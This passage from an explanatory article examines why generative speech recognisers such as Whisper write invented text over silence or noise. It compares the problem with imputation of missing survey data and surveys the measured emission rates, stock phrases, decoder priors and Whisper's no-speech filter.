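# Text Invented over Silence: Generative Models and the Statistics of Missing Data

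## Two ways of filling a gap: transcripts and data tables

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. Many recent recognisers are generative models, which produce their output piece by piece, as a chatbot does, and they sometimes produce sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from recorded interviews in which people retold fairy tales. One speaker got as far as "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." and stopped. The recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed those six words correctly and then added "Thank you for watching!" The transcript does not mark which words were spoken and which Whisper added. Most researchers call such text a hallucination, but a plainer word is invention, meaning output text with no basis in the input.

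Statisticians have dealt with gaps for much longer. When a survey respondent skips the question about income, for example, the analyst has to decide what to put in the empty cell. Replacing a missing value with an estimated or randomly drawn one is called imputation, and statisticians have a developed theory of when it is safe and how to report the uncertainty it adds. Whether that theory is useful for Whisper depends on how similar the two kinds of filling are.

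### From sound to text

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. It trained the program on 680,000 hours of internet audio, paired with whatever transcripts accompanied that audio (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Whisper converts each 30-second window of audio into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound carries in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every hundredth of a second. A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a sequence of numerical summaries of the sound.

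A second network, the decoder, writes the text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it produces them one at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the transcript. With $x$ for the sound and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

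$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x).$$

Each factor depends on the sound and the text so far. For this reason Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", meaning that it continues a text with a recording as additional input. If the sound stops after "the prince and", the decoder still has a text to continue.

A decoder can pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues start with the most likely tokens and add randomness only when the text looks too repetitive or too improbable. They can also give the decoder the text of the previous window as context, which helps with ambiguous sounds. Errors can also spread between windows, because the program uses the decoder's time marks to decide where the next window begins. Speech systems often include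 a voice activity detector, a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Whisper's designers wanted one model for the whole job, so they trained the decoder to produce a no-speech token when nobody talks.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison that listed 86 models in March 2026, covers several decoder designs. Some recognisers use a large language model as the decoder, one already trained on huge amounts of text and able to write without any audio. Like Whisper's decoder, these take the previous tokens into account when writing each new one.

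The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. An evaluator compares the machine's transcript with a correct one, counts the substituted words ($S$), the deleted words ($D$) and the inserted words ($I$), and divides by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

In the Cinderella segment, the speaker said six words and Whisper inserted four, giving a word error rate of 4/6, or 67%. In a 4,000-word interview, the same insertions would add a tenth of a percentage point, as would four trivial errors. Koenecke and colleagues mention "orchestra violence" written for "orchestra violins", a mistake that readers can easily recognize. Readers have no such clue when an invented sentence reads naturally, and may quote it as the speaker's words. Koenecke and colleagues also cite Rita Frieske and Bertram Shi, who found that word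 error rate "cannot differentiate between hallucinatory and non-hallucinatory models". On a recording in which nobody speaks, the rate is undefined because $N$ is zero.

Whisper is no longer the best speech recogniser by word error rate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites an average of 8.1% for the newer Canary-1B-v2 and 9.9% for Whisper large-v3, on the 25 languages that Canary covers. But Whisper covers 99 languages, its licence allows commercial use, and it handles speakers who switch languages mid-sentence comparatively well. People download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival. Developers also train newer recognisers, including Canary, on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults matter beyond its own users.

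### Filling an empty cell

Suppose a survey asks five people for their yearly income. Four answer, with 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars. The fifth, E, leaves the question blank. An analyst wants the average income and its standard error, a measure of how far the average may be off because the survey reached only a few people. The table shows the results of different ways of filling E's cell.

| Treatment of E's cell | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Standard error |
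|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 35 | 6.5 |
| Mean of the others | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Random draw, first try | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 32 | 5.8 |
| Random draw, second try | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 36 | 5.1 |
| Random draw, third try | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 38 | 5.8 |

Filling in the missing income with the mean leaves the average unchanged but cuts the standard error from 6.5 to 5.0, so the result looks more precise even though the analyst has learned nothing new. The standard error falls because the calculation now includes five incomes instead of four, and the fifth equals the mean, which makes incomes look more alike than they are. Stef van Buuren shows the same effect on real data in *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of his textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data*. In daily air measurements from 1973, filling in missing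 ozone values with the mean reduces their standard deviation from 33 to 28.7 and their correlation with sunshine from 0.35 to 0.30.

A more sophisticated way of filling gaps can distort the data in the opposite direction. Van Buuren also predicts each missing ozone value from that day's sunshine, and the correlation between ozone and sunshine rises to 0.39 because the predicted values all lie on a straight line, unlike real ones. Each filled value may be the best available guess, but together they are "too good to be true". He considers this probably the most dangerous of the simple methods.

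A random draw avoids some of this. In the survey, the analyst picks one of the four reported incomes at random and copies it into E's cell. On average, this preserves more of the spread between people than filling in the mean does. In van Buuren's ozone data, the equivalent step is to add random noise to each prediction, which, done well, also preserves the correlation. But the standard error in the survey is still too small, at 5.1 or 5.8 depending on the draw, because the formula treats the copied figure as E's own answer. According to *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, the same problem affects any single imputation followed by an ordinary calculation, because the calculation does not distinguish observed from imputed data.

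Multiple imputation repeats the draw and keeps all the results. The last three rows of the table are three completed versions of one survey, identical except for one cell, with averages of 32, 36 and 38. Those averages differ only because E did not answer, so their spread shows how much the missing answer affects the average. *1.4 Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, also in van Buuren's book, gives two examples to show that draws vary less when the missing value can be guessed with more confidence. Nearly every draw will be "yes" for a respondent who can walk but skipped the question about getting up from a chair. Draws for a respondent's height will vary a good deal if all that is known about her is that she is a woman.

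The American statistician Donald Rubin proposed the method in 1977 in response to a problem with missing incomes. *2.1 Historic overview*, also by van Buuren, describes how this came about. The US Census Bureau filled gaps in its Current Population Survey by copying an answer from a similar respondent, a technique called the hot deck. Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project of the Bureau and the Social Security Administration, noticed that this made it impossible to calculate the variance properly and asked Rubin what to do instead.

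Repeated draws do not make a filled-in value true, though, because if the assumed distribution is wrong, every draw reflects the same error. The economist Charles Manski objects that analysts rarely have good reason to trust the distribution they draw from, and he calls the attraction of the technique "the allure of making stuff up". In the Census Bureau's survey for 2001, income data were missing for 43.6% of the families interviewed. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, calculates that without any assumption about those families, the poverty rate could lie anywhere between 11.0% and 31.5%. The Bureau's imputations reduce that range to a single figure, 14.6%, by relying on an assumption nobody had checked.

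### An imputation without a flag

An invented sentence in a transcript resembles a single imputation entered in a data table without being marked. The recogniser reaches audio with little or no evidence about words and inserts text that would be plausible in some transcript, and the reader takes that text for speech. Choosing the most likely token at every step corresponds roughly to filling a cell with the best prediction, while sampling tokens corresponds to filling it with a random draw.

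Text that Whisper invents can look much like a random draw. Koenecke and colleagues ran one recording through Whisper twice, a few weeks apart. The speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping two or three sticks in egg wash. A user who runs the program once sees only one of these additions, just as a reader of a singly imputed table sees only one income for E. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) makes a related connection by applying ideas from multiple imputation to the uncertainty of language models.

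The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US agency for education data, requires in its *Statistical Standards* that every imputed value in a data file be clearly identified. The identification goes in a separate field, an imputation flag, which should also name the imputation method and may not be blank. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* lists such flags among the measures that an imputation procedure might include, along with keeping the original, unedited values in the file. Fl

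ags matter because analysts who treat imputed values as reported ones substantially underestimate their standard errors when much of the data is missing, as an expert panel advising NCES warned in a report on the website of the National Institute of Statistical Sciences. A plain-text transcript has no flag field. Zolkepli regards a plausible sentence over silence as worse than an error message, because no later processing step can distinguish it from speech.

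The likeness may fail in two places, one of which is purpose. A statistician decides to fill a gap, chooses a model for the missing values and can defend or revise that choice, whereas Whisper fills gaps without anyone having asked it to. The statistician usually wants a sound estimate for a whole population, so it hardly matters whether E really earned 40 thousand dollars. NCES cautions that imputation may be inappropriate when someone is examining the data of one particular school or library. People mostly read transcripts that way, to learn what a particular speaker said on a particular occasion.

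Still, the training taught Whisper something closer to imputation than its designers intended. Radford and colleagues noticed during development that the model wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, and 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking, so the model had learned to supply a value that its input did not contain. The speakers did have names, so this was missing data in the ordinary sense. The researchers removed the behavior by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

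Silence is harder to treat as missing data. The course handout *lecture 1 notes* paraphrases a textbook definition by Roderick Little and Rubin, under which a value is missing, roughly, if it would have been meaningful for the analysis had somebody observed it. E has an income, whether or not E reports it. An unmarried respondent has no spouse, so "age of spouse" should be blank. Statisticians need to distinguish such a structural absence, where no value ever existed, from a value that went unrecorded. When a passing lorry drowns out a word, there is a true word to recover, and a recogniser that fills it in can fairly be said to impute it, but a recording of an empty room has no word to recover. The Cinderella recording lies between the two, since the speaker may well have had the next words in mind. Even a good guess at them, such as "they fell in love", would be wrong in a record of what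 the speaker said.

Leaving a gap empty is an old alternative to filling it. *2.1 Historic overview* mentions a European world map of 1459 with fictitious continents in the unexplored regions; a century later, maps showed coastlines and left the interiors white. We need evidence to tell whether speech recognisers can do something similar, and whether the comparison between transcripts and data tables is useful at all. Which inputs lead a recogniser to invent text, and do Rubin's classes of missing data, which are based on why a value is missing, help explain the pattern? How should a transcript report confidence in a passage that the recogniser may have filled in? Can a model learn to write nothing over silence without also dropping words that someone said?

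## What speech recognisers write when nobody is speaking

The simplest way to test whether a recogniser invents text is to give it audio in which nobody talks, such as silence, room noise, traffic or music. The correct transcript is empty, so nobody has to judge whether the output matches what a speaker said. The usual measure is the emission rate, the share of non-speech clips for which the recogniser writes something. Published rates for Whisper large-v3 include 40% and 100%. Most of the difference seems to come from how researchers ran the program and what they counted.

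### One model, many emission rates

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. Their 301,317 clips came mostly from AudioSet, a library of labelled sounds from YouTube, and included 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They excluded every clip whose label suggested speech, voices or singing. They also excluded all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. They set the language to English, switched off random sampling and left Whisper's other settings at their defaults. Whisper large-v3 wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 clips, or 40.3%.

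Zolkepli found much higher rates for the same model. He used 42 clips of artificial room tone, 600 clips of music and 1,168 clips of other sounds labelled as containing no voice. Large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. It wrote something on all 1,810 clips, even if only a full stop. The figure for silence is rough because a single clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing.

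Zolkepli warns that published rates for one model on the same audio can differ more than tenfold, depending on whether an author counts only words or any output. His own results show a smaller effect; the largest gap for large-v3 is between 61.9% and 100%. The counting method also cannot explain why his rates are so far above the 40.3% reported by Barański and colleagues, because they also ignored bare punctuation. The difference is more likely due to a filter in OpenAI's program.

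The filter uses two numbers. One is the probability $p$ that the decoder assigns to the no-speech token at the start of a window. The other is the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in the text it goes on to write:

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

By default, the program discards the text only if $p$ is above 0.6 and $\bar{\ell}$ is below −1, meaning a typical token probability below about 37%. Text to which the decoder assigns a high probability therefore stays in the transcript, however high $p$ is. Barański and colleagues kept the default settings, so the filter was presumably active. Zolkepli took the most likely token at each step and used none of the program's safeguards. He argues that this is closer to how companies run Whisper, because vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, does not offer these safeguards.

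UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise up to four seconds long, makes the effect easier to see, because four teams have used it:

- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output at all.
- Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, took 150 of the clips, left out categories that might contain words, and counted a transcript only if it contained a letter.
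- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, counted every clip that passed the default filter, without looking at the text.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded text whenever $p$ was above 0.6, however probable the text was, and counted whatever remained.

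| Measurement on UrbanSound8K | Filter | Does bare punctuation count? | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None mentioned | Yes | 99.97% | – |
| Borodin and colleagues | None | No | 97% | 100% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Both conditions | Yes | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | No-speech probability only | Yes | 76.1% | 12.3% |

For the small model, the last two rates differ more than fivefold, although both teams used a threshold of 0.6. The second condition probably explains most of the difference, because the small model often assigns high probability both to silence and to the text it writes. The threshold also matters. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied it for Whisper medium, text remained on 42.75% of clips at a threshold of 0.7 and on 13.08% at 0.4, averaged over three collections of sounds.

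The rate also depends on the source of the clips, though the pattern differs between models. Using their own counting rule, Aparin and colleagues found that large-v3 had a rate of 63.1% on the noise recordings in MUSAN, a standard audio collection, 75.0% on FSD50K, a library of everyday sounds, and 92.0% on WHAM!, a set of background noise. Whisper small had its highest rate on FSD50K, at 81.9%, and on WHAM! its rate was only 66.9%. Stray voices do not seem to explain these high rates, because removing FSD50K clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds lowered the rate for large-v3 only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

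Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report just 21.35% for large-v3 on their own selection from FSD50K. They give the same figure for Whisper small, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### Clip length, added noise and search settings

Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of their clips to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. The dip at ten seconds may not hold for other recordings. In another of the paper's tests, Whisper wrote text for between 31% and 49% of ten-second AudioSet clips, depending on the type of sound. The 200 clips were also unusually likely to trigger output, and Whisper wrote text for 70.5% of them at their original lengths. The results show more clearly that a particular sound does not lead to a particular text, since at most 31% of the outputs after a change of length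 repeated what Whisper had written for the original clip.

Most recordings that people want transcribed contain speech as well as gaps. The team therefore took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech audio before the speech, after it or on both sides. Invented text is harder to identify when some of the transcript is genuine, so they counted only loops, meaning immediate repetitions of the same words, and phrases from a list of known inventions. They found such text in 0.3% of files with one second of added audio, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty.

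Noise underneath the speech made little difference, raising the share at thirty seconds to 46.1%. Adding silence was nearly as risky as adding sounds, with invented text in 17.1% of files compared with 21.1% for sounds of the same range of lengths. The team suspects that part of the problem begins once a file exceeds Whisper's 30-second window, because the program then applies extra rules to decide how to continue.

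Two settings modestly affected how often Whisper invented text. The first, beam search, follows several candidate transcripts at once and keeps the most probable. This more thorough search made invention more common. The team found invented text in 19.5% of files with one candidate and 28.2% with five, or 37.4% with five when noise also ran under the speech. The second setting skips long silences when the program detects a possible invention. It reduced the share from 19.5% to between 14.7% and 17.8%, depending on the minimum length of silence it skipped.

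### "Thank you" and other stock phrases

Much of what Whisper writes over non-speech audio is short and repetitive. In the large test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up 24.8% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common texts, which also include "so", "the", "you" and "oh my god", made up half of the outputs. Other outputs, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", plainly come from video subtitles. Zolkepli reports similar phrases in other languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thanks for watching".

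The 121,378 outputs contained 41,231 different texts, and nearly 40,000 of those appeared only once, so about a third of the outputs were one-offs. Some would be alarming in a real transcript, including one obscene threat of violence.

A stray "so" raises the emission rate as much as a complete invented sentence does. On UrbanSound8K, Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of clips as just "so", and that only 8.5% of its outputs were longer than five tokens.

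Some outputs repeat the same text in a loop. Barański's team found loops in 9.1% of the outputs in the large test, and in 21.0% of those for animal sounds. Zolkepli, who counted only runs of six or more identical tokens, found them in large-v3's output for less than 1% of real voice-free clips. Long loops occur mainly in particular versions of Whisper. Zolkepli also tested clips in which a word or other unit recurred a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, the faster "turbo" version wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained. Large-v3 was usually accurate.

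A few outputs do have some basis in the sound. "Meow" is among the fifteen most common texts in Barański's test. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog", but their list also includes "i'm the best" for a rooster and "thank you" for a jackhammer. They also mention applause marks, like those in subtitles for deaf viewers. Such a mark may describe the sound correctly, though it is not speech. Borodin and colleagues remove sound labels before they count, but a simple test for empty output does not distinguish an applause mark from an invented sentence.

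Zolkepli merged four public lists into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. He then checked 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector had found no speech. Phrases in the lexicon exactly matched 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's. Only about a fifth of the outputs matched on recordings from the same source that contained speech.

Zolkepli searched for clips on which Large-v3 wrote words, so the fact that it did so on nearly all of the 4,421 clips doesn't show how often this happens in general. The match rate may also be too high. Three quarters of the lexicon comes from Barański's list of Whisper's outputs, and both researchers drew mostly on AudioSet, so some recordings may have contributed to both the lexicon and the test.

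If Whisper keeps writing the same phrases, a program can delete them afterwards. Barański's team tried this with a shorter list, which they call a "bag of hallucinations". They kept only phrases that had appeared more than four times over non-speech audio and had a low probability under a separate statistical model of English. "Thanks for watching" met the second condition, but "Thank you", the phrase Whisper invented most often, did not. People say it so often that always deleting it would remove real speech.

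The paper tests the list on new recordings of speech with added sounds. Without any treatment, the word error rate was 104.8%, because Whisper inserted so many words. Collapsing loops and deleting listed phrases reduced it to 17.1%. A good voice activity detector alone reduced it to 8.0%, and the two together reduced it to 6.5%. These error rates are better evidence than the paper's report that no inventions remained after deletion, because the detector used for that report looks for the same loops and phrases that the program had just removed.

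Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a shorter list from 1,200 clips of environmental sounds, and it helped much less. Deleting its phrases reduced large-v3's emission rate from 44.25% to 38.75% on other clips from the same collection, and only from 76.08% to 75.41% on UrbanSound8K.

### Recognisers other than Whisper

Borodin and colleagues ran 15 recognisers on the same 630 clips. For every recogniser, they counted a clip if at least one letter remained in the output after they removed sound labels, punctuation and digits. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

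| Recogniser | Design | Digital silence | Room tone | Noise | Sound events | City noise | Music | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 25 | 25 | 88 | 60 | 97 | 97 | 77.0 |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 86.8 |
| Canary-1B | Encoder-decoder | 100 | 100 | 74 | 89 | 97 | 19 | 77.5 |
| OWSM v3.1 | Encoder-decoder | 78 | 100 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 92.7 |
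| HuBERT-large | CTC | 0 | 0 | 75 | 82 | 35 | 100 | 61.4 |
| Conformer-CTC | CTC | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 11.1 |
| Emformer-RNN-T | Transducer | 0 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 5 | 83 | 24.8 |
| Conformer-RNN-T | Transducer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

NVIDIA's Canary and OWSM, an open project modelled on Whisper, write text in the same way as Whisper and invent it at similarly high rates. The other two designs, CTC (connectionist temporal classification) and the transducer, work through the recording in short slices and can assign a "blank" to a slice that contains nothing to write. CTC labels each slice without regard to the text so far, while a transducer also takes earlier text into account. Recognisers of these two designs wrote nothing on either kind of silence, and when they wrote something over other sounds, it was usually a short fragment.

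Conformer-RNN-T rarely wrote text when nobody was speaking, and it also recognised speech accurately. Its word error rate on clear read English was 1.65%, compared with 2.02% for Whisper large-v3. Wang and colleagues independently found a low rate of invented text for a Conformer-CTC model, 13.52% on UrbanSound8K when any output was counted.

The table also shows why a test needs several kinds of sound. Whisper medium made no errors on silence but failed on nearly everything else. Canary, surprisingly, wrote text on every silent clip but on only 19% of the music.

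Canary and Whisper differ more when measured by how much text they invent. *Less is More* (2024), the paper that introduced Canary, counts invented characters per minute over 48 hours of non-speech audio from MUSAN. Whisper large-v3 wrote 114.8 and Canary-1B wrote 70.75, or 38% fewer, even though their emission rates in the table are almost identical. The two tests use different clip lengths and different selections of sounds, so the results need not conflict. Canary may also write on as many clips as Whisper but write less each time. NVIDIA lists the same test on the information page for a later model, *canary-180m-flash*.

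Measurements are much scarcer for recognisers built on large language models. The most useful come from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of whispered speech. The team measured how often recognisers wrote anything at all when given 1,000 difficult clips of machine hum, wind and other noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and its competitor Seed-ASR each wrote something on 25.2% of the clips, Fun-ASR on 29.3%, and a version of Qwen2-Audio that the team had trained further on 35.5%. These rates are well below most reported for Whisper large-v3, but the team gives no Whisper figure for these clips. Some of the clips also contain very faint speech, so the output might occasionally reflect words in the recording.

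Developers sometimes publish far lower figures. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports an invention rate of 0.014% to 0.345% for a version of Qwen3-ASR, depending on the type of recording. Those recordings contain speech, and a recogniser that rarely invents text during speech can still invent it often when nobody is speaking.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports what kinds of extra words models write when silence is inserted into speech, but not how many clips are affected. For Whisper small, 57–60% of the extra words were part of repetition loops. The share was 31–43% for IBM's Granite-Speech and under 4% for Qwen3-ASR. Fewer loops are not necessarily an improvement, because readers may find invented text harder to notice when it doesn't repeat.

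General audio models can invent speech even when asked to describe audio rather than transcribe it. *MECAT* (2025), a test of audio understanding, includes two segments without discernible speech. One version of Qwen2.5-Omni described a speaker who said "I'm gonna be a daddy", and Step-Audio-2-mini quoted an apology. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either segment. Two segments are too few to estimate a rate. A model describing audio can also state that there is no speech, an option that transcripts do not normally include.

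The main commercial transcription services seem to have no published emission rates. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a test of African-accented English, comes closest. Its error scores on silence-related recordings are 44.5 for GPT-4o Transcribe, 43.5 for Amazon's service and 31.4 for Google's Chirp 3, against 41.9 for Whisper large-v3. These are not percentages of clips, since one recogniser scores 211.6, but they suggest that commercial systems have no great advantage over Whisper on such recordings. The GDELT Project, which monitors news broadcasts, gives only a qualitative comparison in *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models*. Google's first Chirp model correctly ignored music in television news, whereas its successor frequently wrote words during it and often repeated itself.

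Newer systems mostly compete on how accurately they transcribe speech. The Decoder's *GPT-Transcribe improves on its predecessor* cites a ranking by word error rate in which ElevenLabs Scribe v2 leads with 2.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral's Voxtral Small. The noise test in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) also uses word error rate, on read speech with noise mixed in. Neither test measures what a system writes when nobody is speaking.

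In July 2026, OpenAI introduced two replacements for Whisper in *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*. According to its *Speech to text* guide, the company will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on February 26, 2027. Researchers have tested Whisper on hundreds of thousands of non-speech clips, but there are no public figures for how its replacements handle such clips.

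## Why a decoder writes text without evidence

Whisper's decoder ranks the possible next tokens whether or not the recording contains a voice, and one always ranks highest. Zolkepli attributes invented text to this design, arguing that when the sound provides little evidence, the decoder falls back on the fluent text it learned to write. In the model card released with Whisper's code, OpenAI (2022) similarly hypothesized that the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. "Decoder prior" is a convenient name for what a decoder tends to write when the input gives it little evidence.

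### Prior and evidence

The probability of a transcript given the recording $x$ is a product of next-token probabilities, and Bayes' rule splits each of them into two parts:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\underbrace{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{\frac{P(x\mid y_{\le t})}{P(x\mid y_{<t})}}_{\text{evidence}}.$$

$y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ also includes the token at $t$. The prior is the token's probability given only the preceding text. The evidence term is above 1 if adding the token makes the recording more probable, and below 1 if it makes it less probable.

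Suppose that after "the prince and", the text alone gives "they" a probability of 40%, "she" 35% and "the" 25%. If the speaker clearly says "she", the recording might be fifty times as probable with that word as with either of the others, which raises the probability of "she" to 96%. If the recording is equally probable with all three words, the evidence term is 1 for each, so the probabilities don't change and the decoder writes "they".

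This explains why a decoder invents a word when a lorry drowns one out, but it does not fully explain why it invents text over silence. A silent recording is strong evidence that nobody spoke. Suppose the empty transcript has a prior probability of only 1%, but silence is a thousand times as probable when nobody speaks as when somebody does. Given silence, the probability of the empty transcript is then 91%. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore usually write nothing over silence, even with a strong prior for text. So something must have kept Whisper from learning how strongly silence indicates that nobody spoke.

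The split into prior and evidence is also only an approximation. Older recognisers had one component for the sound and another for the language, and engineers could inspect each. Whisper is a single network that learned the left-hand side of the equation directly, and no number inside it corresponds exactly to either term on the right. Radford and colleagues suspect that the strong decoder accounts for part of Whisper's robustness, but they could not separate its contribution from the encoder's.

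A network trained in this way bases the probability of each text on how often that text accompanied similar sounds in the training data. If 10% of the training windows with soft closing music had the caption "Thanks for watching", a perfectly trained model would give that caption a probability of about 10% whenever it received such music. The model's errors over silence may therefore begin with errors in its training data.

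### Captions that do not match the sound

Whisper's training data includes internet transcripts that may be inaccurate, which is why *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey, calls the approach weak supervision. But the data covers far more accents, microphones and background noises than any carefully transcribed collection.

Radford and colleagues removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without a single comma, and checked that the written language matched the spoken one. After training a first model, they manually inspected large data sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it. They removed the low-quality sources they found, but examining whole sources will miss a few badly timed captions in an otherwise good one.

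The team cut every recording into 30-second windows and paired each window with the part of the transcript that fell within it, so a caption that appears several seconds late can land in a window where nobody is talking. A subtitler may also add an unspoken credit or farewell over the closing music. In both cases, training treats the caption as the correct transcript of a window without speech. Aparin and colleagues attribute Whisper's invented text to such pairs, arguing that the model learned a spurious link between non-speech audio and fluent text.

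Radford and colleagues also trained on windows without speech, but included them at a reduced rate, which they do not specify. This could have made stray captions more influential. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 silent windows have a stray caption, so text accompanies 5% of the silence. If the team used captions to recognise speech, it would keep all 50 of those windows. If it also kept only one in ten of the other 950, 95 would remain, and text would then accompany 34% of the silence. The team does not say how it identified windows without speech, but the no-speech token is named "no captions" in the first public version of the code, which suggests that they did use captions.

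The stock phrases fit this account. "Thanks for watching" and "subtitles by the amara org community" are rare in conversation but common at the end of online videos. Other outputs could equally come from general patterns of language. For more than half of one collection of city noises, large-v3 produced "So", an ordinary way to begin a sentence. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot count how often each phrase accompanied silence.

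OWSM, the open project modelled on Whisper, has an even higher emission rate, although it was trained on public research corpora. Bad captions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They probably affect which phrases a recogniser invents more than whether it invents any.

### The no-speech token

Whisper can signal that a window contains no speech. Radford and colleagues trained the decoder to begin its output for each window with a few special tokens that describe the task. The first marks the start of the transcript, and the second normally identifies the language. If the window has no speech, the second should be the no-speech token instead.

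Zolkepli nevertheless writes of Whisper that "Silence is not a token it can emit." This is wrong about the training but nearly right about how the program works. OpenAI's code records the probability of the no-speech token once, at the start of the window. It then sets that probability to zero each time it chooses a token, so the no-speech token never appears in the output. The recorded probability is used in a later check, but the decoder writes text regardless.

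The decoder could still leave a window empty by picking the end token straight away, but the code also forbids the end token and a lone space as the first output. With the default settings, the first output is usually a time mark, and the end token is allowed after that. If a user turns time marks off, the first output has to be text, even if it is only a full stop. A similar rule may be one reason why all three OpenAI models in Zolkepli's test wrote something on every clip. But two Malay versions of Whisper left many of the same clips blank, so the rule cannot have applied to every model he tested.

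The default settings also forbid musical notes, brackets and similar symbols. OpenAI added this ban to keep speaker names and sound descriptions out of transcripts, but it may sometimes cause the decoder to invent text. Suppose that during music the decoder gives a musical note a probability of 60%, "Thank" 14%, the end token 12% and all other tokens 14% combined. The program would normally write the note. Because the note is banned, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, which raises "Thank" to 35% and the end token to 30%. It then writes "Thank" and records its probability as 35% instead of 14%.

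### How an invented phrase passes the silence check

The filter for text over silence is the last part of a longer procedure. In the code from OpenAI, the program handles each window as follows:

1. The program pads the window to 30 seconds if necessary, runs the encoder and stores the no-speech probability.
2. It writes a text by choosing the most probable permitted token at each step, and calculates the average log-probability of those tokens.
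3. If the average is below −1, or if the text is so repetitive that a compression program shrinks it by a factor of more than 2.4, it writes the text again with random draws. It can do this up to five times, with more randomness each time, and stops when a version passes both tests.
4. If the no-speech probability is above 0.6, it marks the window as silent.
5. If the average log-probability of the final version is above −1, it removes that mark and keeps the text.

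The last step is an override that protects real speech, since a quiet speaker may produce a no-speech probability of 0.7 and still be easy to transcribe. Skipping that window would delete up to half a minute of words. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone did not separate speech from silence well enough, and that adding the second threshold made the check more reliable. It reduced the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. Those recordings are mostly speech, so the result is weak evidence about clips in which nobody talks.

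The weakness of the override is that an average can hide a doubtful decision. Suppose Whisper receives a window of room noise and gives silence a probability of 0.9. After the opening time mark, "Thank" has a probability of 0.35 and the end token 0.30, so the program writes "Thank". The rest of the phrase is then easy to predict from the text alone. "You" gets 0.98, "for" 0.95 and "watching" 0.98. The average log-probability of the four words is

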